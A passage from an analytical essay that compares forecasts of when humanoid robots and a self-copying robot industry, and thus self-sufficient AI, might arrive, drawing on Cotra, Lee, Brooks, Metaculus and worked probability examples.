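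A fly's doubling time also isn't strictly a limit on speed. Evolution favoured flies that survived and left offspring, and a designer who cared only about speed might do better. Flies and rats are best treated as evidence about the organism-like machine, or about the small semi-biological machines that Cotra thinks could bypass robots. The input–output tables are a much closer comparison for an industry of robots, mines and steelworks, and they give a doubling time of about a year.

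Size may explain much of the gap between the two. A small part takes less time to cut, move and assemble than a large one. An engineer who commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that a self-copying machine shop could double in about five weeks if everything in it were a fifth of normal size, which is close to the doubling time for rats. Furnaces and electric motors don't speed up as readily when they shrink, and the shop would have to build full-sized machines before it was much use to anyone else.

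## Turn the requirements into dates

An industry that doubles every year can't get started until robots can do the work. Forecasts of when that will happen range from 2028 to never, partly because forecasters have different work in mind. Cotra notes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that when people expect a milestone within a few years, changing its definition can easily double or triple the time they expect it to take.

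### Useful humanoids

People who sell robots, or the chips inside them, tend to give the earliest dates. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told journalists in March 2025 that humanoids were "a few-years-away problem" and not a five-year one, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*. Elon Musk claims that general-purpose robots will bring an age of "amazing abundance", Hindustan Times reports, but he gives no date, so nobody can check the claim. His target of 20,000 Optimus robots a week by the end of 2027 can be checked, but Tesla could meet it with robots that aren't yet useful.

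Rodney Brooks has made the most detailed case for a long wait. He co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, later sold thousands of two-armed factory robots, and now runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he predicted that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

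His main argument is about touch, which nobody can record, transmit and play back as engineers can with sound. Software learned to transcribe speech, label pictures and write text from huge amounts of data, but only after engineers had put the data into a suitable form. Speech systems, for example, usually cut sound into slices about 25 milliseconds long and split each slice into bands of pitch. Engineers knew how to do this because telephone companies had long needed to compress speech while keeping it intelligible.

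Human hands depend heavily on touch. Each has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In two videos from Umeå University in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds, but needs four times as long when her fingertips are numbed. Brooks therefore thinks that Figure and Tesla, which train robots on videos of people using their hands, are collecting the wrong data.

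But the woman did light the match, and a robot that took four times as long as a person could still be worth having for some jobs, since it can work through the night. One of Brooks's readers pointed out that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that she is a law clerk and that her dexterity is far below what factory work requires. People who weld with a two-pronged hook are a better counterexample, although they can feel forces through the arm that holds the hook.

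Brooks's argument is strong against training on video alone but weaker against robots with touch sensors, which some robot hands already have. He describes a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that records touch data with a sensor-covered robot hand attached to a person's glove. If he is right, companies may have to collect much of their data again, which would take years but not necessarily decades.

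Brooks also warns that humanoids are dangerous when they fall. They balance using powerful motors, which can swing the legs fast enough to injure somebody if the robot loses its balance. A robot twice as tall weighs about eight times as much and falls from twice the height, so it hits the ground with about 16 times the energy. He advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking humanoid. A commenter speaking for Agility replied that factories already keep industrial robots behind barriers, and that a robot safe enough to work outside them was at most 24 months away, which would mean late 2027. If Agility is wrong, the delay will hold up humanoids in nursing homes but not in mines with no people in them.

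Brooks (2026) repeats his view in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, predicting that the dexterity of robots in actual use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", although he thinks it may improve markedly. He expects dexterous hands to become generally available between 2030 and 2040. He also lists 12 reasons to doubt what the heads of humanoid companies promise. At least three were already out of date: that humanoids had done no practical work, that their batteries lasted only minutes, and that they couldn't recharge themselves. Figure's robots had worked at BMW for more than 1,250 hours, and the Walker S2 had changed its own battery. His objection that humanoids can't physically support a frail person still holds.

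In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks ruled out two kinds of robot before 2028. Writing in mid-2026, he said there would be no robot that helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and none that carries a parcel from a van into a house. He has scored his own forecasts every year since making them in 2018, and finds that he was slightly too optimistic. That is a good record, but many of the forecasts give only the earliest possible date. "No earlier than 2028" is correct whether the robot arrives in 2029 or 2090, so the record shows that Brooks is good at spotting hype but is much weaker evidence of when the robots will arrive.

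His forecast of profitable use depends on what counts as dexterity. Agility rents out Digit for $8,500 a month, about twice the monthly cost that Sankar estimated from the company's filing. If picking up plastic boxes counts, the first profitable humanoid could arrive long before 2035. Brooks expects plenty of robots called humanoids within 15 years, many of them with wheels and two-fingered grippers. He disagrees with Huang much more about robots with human-like hands than about robots that do useful work.

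### Brains or bodies?

Cotra suspects that humanoids aren't very useful yet mainly because their software isn't good enough, the same problem that held back self-driving cars. Lee attributes more of the problem to their hands, energy use and repair costs. If Cotra is right, existing robots could become useful as soon as better software arrives, but if Lee is right, someone has to design, test and build better bodies first.

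OpenAI didn't design its language model Astra for the physical world, but Hindustan Times reports that Astra can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when it is connected to a robot arm and given video from the robot's point of view. A better model can therefore give an existing arm new skills, although painting needs much less force and sensitivity than changing an actuator.

The other result comes from an unedited hour-long video of a Figure humanoid sorting packages on a conveyor belt, some time before the company's 200-hour run. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reports that Figure claimed 95 percent accuracy and that the robot was roughly four times slower than an average worker. The body could therefore do the job, though slowly. At the pace of Xiaomi's robot, 95 percent accuracy would mean about 19 failures in an eight-hour shift, compared with nearly four for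 a person. Better software could probably close most of this gap, as it did for Xiaomi, but an hour of sorting packages doesn't show that the hands will last a year.

Together, the two results favour Cotra for simple jobs. Rivière and Denain also identified software as the main bottleneck, because robots rarely transferred a skill to new objects and places. Most robots were also 3 to 10 times slower than people, but Rivière and Denain considered this less serious because a robot can work 20 hours a day.

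Lee has a better case on fine work. The best robot hands now match human hands for dexterity, according to Hindustan Times, but the roboticist Ludovic Righetti says they are less sensitive. A person can easily find a single grain of sand by touch. Robot hands also last only one to four months in heavy use. Updating a language model can't fix that, though gentler movements would help.

Having a skilled person operate the robot remotely can help separate the two explanations. If the person can change an actuator with the robot's hands, the body is good enough and only the software is missing. If the person fails, the cause is less clear, because remote operators get little sense of touch or force. Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, guesses from videos that robots trained by remote operators are accurate to within 1 to 3 centimetres, which is good enough to fold towels but far too imprecise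 to start a 5-millimetre screw.

### Robots that assemble robots

Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the Californian robotics lab Pantograph, told Hindustan Times that in less than two years, so before the end of 2028, a robot would be able to assemble other robots of its kind. He argues that once robots can reliably perform single dexterous actions, existing AI will be able to chain them into complex tasks.

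Most of the difficulty is reliability. UBTECH's humanoid contains more than 2,000 screws. If a robot drives each one correctly 99.9 percent of the time, the chance that it gets all 2,000 right is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14 percent. A robot that notices a crooked screw and tries again can do far better, so checking its own work may matter more than greater precision. A first demonstration by 2028 is plausible, especially if engineers design the robot for easy assembly, though NASA's team thought in 1980 that five years would be enough. Gajewski's forecast covers only assembly from finished parts, which a robot could do while people still made every chip and magnet.

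Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, give slightly later dates for similar skills. Denain and Rivière launched a series of robotics questions with the site in April 2026. In mid-October, Metaculus forecasters expected commercially available robots to assemble IKEA furniture on their own by November 2029 and a personal computer by February 2030. They expected general-purpose robots to build a small house by August 2032. In June, Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* gave August 2030, six months later than the October forecast. Each estimate comes from only 16 to 32 forecasters, so a few new participants could shift it.

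A Metaculus question with 112 forecasters is closer to the humanoid that people maintain. In July, the forecast was a 74 percent chance that a general-purpose robot costing less than $20,000 would be able to learn new tasks from video before 2030. Such a robot might still learn slowly or break often.

The furniture and computer questions are relevant to repair because changing an actuator takes similar skills, such as undoing screws, reaching into a tight space and plugging in flexible cables. Rivière and Denain assessed how close robots were to doing tasks like those in the questions. In their version of the computer task, a robot has to connect at least three types of cable inside a standard case, and the computer has to start afterwards. As of February 2026, no robot had attempted the whole task. The Chinese battery maker CATL claimed that its humanoids plugged flexible cables into battery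 packs with 99 percent reliability and at human speed, but those sockets are much easier to reach than those inside a computer case.

Assembling furniture was further off. Rivière and Denain required a robot to build a piece it hadn't trained on, taking at most four times as long as a person would. The closest they found was a robot in Berkeley that held planks in place while a person drove the screws. For the Metaculus forecast to be right, robots have to get from there to a commercial product in less than four years. If they do, robots should have the manual skill to maintain a fleet of robots around 2030. The fleet's owners will also need robots with parts that other robots can reach.

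The table matches the main forecasts, including those of Cotra and Lee, to the ability each one concerns.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Date | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | Humanoids that work in the real world | A few years from March 2025 | People-maintained humanoid |
| Brooks | First profitable humanoid with minimal dexterity | After September 2035 | People-maintained humanoid |
| Gajewski | A robot that assembles its siblings | By late 2028 | Skill for a robot-maintained fleet |
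| Metaculus | Robots that build a computer | February 2030 | Skill for a robot-maintained fleet |
| Metaculus | Robots that build a small house | August 2032 | One skill for a self-copying industry |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not by early 2036 | Self-copying industry |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Median around 2076 | Self-copying industry |

Gajewski and Lee could both be right, although their forecasts look furthest apart. A robot could assemble another in 2028 while chip plants still need people in 2070. Brooks and Cotra are harder to reconcile, even though their forecasts are about different abilities. If robot hands are still pathetic in 2036, robots could run all of industry by then only if somebody redesigned the machines for clumsy hands or used specialised robots instead. Lee similarly suggests that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks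 if machines had bigger knobs.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks that self-sufficient AI, which would survive and multiply without people, might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee's median forecast is 50 years, with less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. They were debating the same milestone, so their forecasts really do conflict.

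Lee starts from the history of simpler robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university campus where a company called Starship was delivering lunch with boxes on wheels that moved at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still rare, even though they needed no breakthrough in hardware. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of repairs, reliability work, human labour and thin profits. Brooks counts at least three people in every robot delivery: one puts the food in, the customer takes it out, and a remote operator helps when something goes wrong. Only the operator is an extra cost, because somebody also has to hand food to a human courier.

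Waymo, Google's robotaxi company, is Lee's other precedent. Ten years ago its software could handle 99 percent of cases, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent, or a hundredth as many mistakes. The cars now work, but Waymo operated in only five major American cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. It also still needs people. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests for human confirmation that replies came late and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 to close doors that passengers have left open.

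Cotra replies that the AI industry will adopt robots much faster. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks will delay adoption by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist. AI companies don't need a city's permission to automate their own research, and they can take over suppliers that move too slowly. This is convincing for software and chip design, but less so for mines and power stations, which are regulated and where accidents can kill people. We therefore can't infer much from Starship and Waymo about how fast a chip company would automate, but they are a fair guide to how long it takes to remove the last people from a system that already mostly works.

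Lee also expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person and 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. Reaching 100 million in that time would still require fast growth. Makers will probably ship roughly 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If production then doubled every year, the total would pass 100 million in about ten years. If it doubled every two years, that would take about 19 years, and if it kept doubling about every seven months, as in 2026, six and a half.

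So Cotra and Lee differ mainly over when to start counting. Cotra thinks today's bodies may already be good enough for a better brain to use, in which case the growth that matters has begun. Lee would start from the finished prototype. When Cotra asked whether he would extrapolate a clear trend of doubling production, he said he would for manufacturing and its costs but not for repairability, since a robot with an elbow that fails every week isn't worth building in any quantity. If the prototype appeared in 2035, mass use would follow between 2045 and 2055, two decades or more before his median. A later prototype or his other objections must account for the rest of his 50 years.

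One of these is that people will keep the last 1 percent of many jobs. For most tasks, a simple robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid, as long as a person brings it the parts. Companies will automate 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire somebody to do the rest. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these remaining tasks at about the same time. Programmers once automated arithmetic and chess separately, but language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time because they trained on a very broad range of text.

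Both could be right about different periods. When people are cheap and easy to hire, a factory gains little by replacing its last few workers. But if an industry that needs people for 1 percent of its work grows a hundredfold, it needs as many workers as it did before the other 99 percent was automated, and any further growth depends on finding more of them. Automating the last 1 percent then becomes much more valuable. Lee's objection is therefore a much stronger reason to forecast a later date for self-sufficient AI, which uses no human labor, than for rapid growth.

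Lee suggests that flesh might keep an advantage over steel because it heals. This argument is weaker, since healing matters only for jobs where no replaceable hand is good enough.

Some published forecasts are even longer than Lee's. *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) concludes that complete independence for AI could take more than a century at current levels of technology, though human help could speed it up considerably. Yamakawa lists 21 technologies, including self-repair and self-replication, and asks chatbots to rate the difficulty of each from 1 to 5, where 5 means a solution may take over a century. The list is useful, but the dates are weak evidence, because chatbots in 2024 had no special knowledge of how long these technologies would take to develop.

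### What the people in chip plants know

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan have tacit knowledge, skill that nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge before anyone vanishes, because automating those jobs is profitable. She also expects AI to get much better at teaching itself a job by reading the textbooks, doing the work badly at first and improving through trial and error.

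Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that chipmakers have an obvious reason to automate. Lee wasn't sure, because he assumed that plants had already automated most routine work, so replacing the remaining staff would save wages without producing many more chips. Cotra replied that the bigger gain would come from building more plants, because AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee agreed that more plants would be profitable, but he suspected that they are hard to build in America because they depend on unwritten expertise.

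If he is right about that, an AI that could learn the expertise would be very valuable, so companies have a reason to try to build one. How long the learning would take is harder to judge. An advanced chip takes roughly three months to make, so an AI that could judge a change only by the finished chip would get about four attempts a year, one after another. Measuring chips partway through production and running many trials at once would make the learning much faster. A few years seems more plausible than decades, provided that the AI starts while the experts are still there to correct it. In Lee's thought experiment the experts disappear overnight, but chipmakers would have good reason to keep them until the AI could do without them.

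Chips also attract far more money than most of the things robots need. Collier asked who would bother to automate the thousands of less glamorous suppliers further up the supply chain. Cotra again answered that general-purpose robots would do this work, since they could learn to make an obscure valve without anyone building a special machine for it. Her forecast therefore depends heavily on robots that can transfer skills to new settings, an ability Rivière and Denain rarely found in early 2026.

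### A shortcut through biology

Cotra thinks there are routes other than robots. A highly intelligent AI in a data centre could direct people and robots in a biology laboratory to make small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In her essay on self-sufficient AI, she imagines that AI might eventually run inside bacteria-like machines that could replicate within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

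The attraction of small machines is closure, meaning that they could make all their own parts, as a bacterium does without a gear grinder or chip plant. Nature has already produced microbes that copy themselves, so the harder problem is computing. Because no bacterium can run a modern AI model, the small machines would have to provide a new kind of computer or learn to build and power the existing kind.

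Davidson and Hadshar expect very small machines to come last, after a stage in which AI directs human workers and another in which robots run the factories. Cotra thinks AI might skip the robots and go straight to the very small machines, but Lee thinks this could take decades. They disagree about how quickly an AI far more intelligent than any person could discover radically new technology, and no example exists to settle the question. Some biology experiments are quick, because bacteria can grow overnight, but working out what to grow is harder.

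A forecaster can estimate the probability of this route separately, then combine it with that of the other route. If robots had a 30 percent chance of producing self-sufficient AI by some year, small machines had a 10 percent chance, and the two were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 37 percent.

### Combine the chances

An extra route raises the chance of success, but an extra requirement along the same route lowers it. Suppose that a self-copying industry needs three things by a given year: durable robot bodies, with a chance of 0.8; robots skilled enough for every job, with a chance of 0.5; and AI that can run chip plants, also with a chance of 0.5. If the three are independent, the chance of having them all is:

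0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2

But the three requirements probably aren't independent. The chance of meeting all three can't exceed the chance of meeting the least likely one, so it is at most 0.5. It reaches 0.5 if robots master every job in exactly the futures where AI masters chip plants, and bodies are always ready in those futures.

Faster AI research is the most likely reason for them to rise together. In her newsletter, Cotra expects that within a couple of years AI will be barely able to continue AI research without people, even if it does so very badly. She guesses that it would take another couple of years for AI to contribute more to the research than people do, and up to a year more for people to become a hindrance. That adds up to about five years. The resulting AI would probably learn new skills, including how to control robots and make chips, from far less data than today's systems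 need. This would make two of the requirements more likely to be met, and the AI could also help engineers design better hands.

The table shows the effect with invented numbers. In it, fast and slow AI research are equally likely, and the three requirements are independent within each row.

| AI research | Durable bodies | Skilled robots | AI that runs chip plants | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
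| Fast | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Slow | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The separate chances are the same as before, but the chance of all three has risen from 0.2 to 0.35. A forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of overcoming ten obstacles will get a tiny number, which will be far too small if one breakthrough would remove most of the obstacles.

This also helps explain the gap between Cotra and Lee. According to Cotra, Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. But he doubts that better AI would do much to speed up factories, repairs and the last 1 percent of jobs, while Cotra expects it to speed up all of them.

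### Count the longest chain

Delays usually overlap, so the slowest requirement sets the date. Suppose that good hands take 5 years, chip-plant skills take 8, and building enough robots takes 10. If work on all three starts now, the industry is ready in 10 years, not 23.

The delays do add up when one step has to wait for another. If nobody could start mass production until the hands were finished, robots would take 5 + 10 = 15 years, and the chip-plant skills would still be ready in time. Lee's 10 to 20 years after a prototype is a delay of this kind. Companies can shorten it by building factories while still improving the robot, as Tesla is doing with Optimus, but they risk filling them with equipment for a design that doesn't work.

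Even when delays overlap, adding requirements pushes the likely date back, because any of them could be the slowest. Suppose three independent requirements each have a 50 percent chance of being ready by 2036. The chance that all three are ready by then is 12.5 percent. The combined chance doesn't reach 50 percent until each requirement has about a 79 percent chance of being ready, since 0.79³ is about 0.5. If their completion dates were perfectly correlated, the chance that all three are ready by 2036 would still be 50 percent.

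Faster AI research would shorten some steps much more than others. An AI could design a better wrist in an afternoon and test its software in simulation, but finding out how long the wrist lasts in ordinary use would still take months or years. Faster research would therefore move the dates for skills and know-how forward together, and move the dates for durable bodies and finished factories forward by less.
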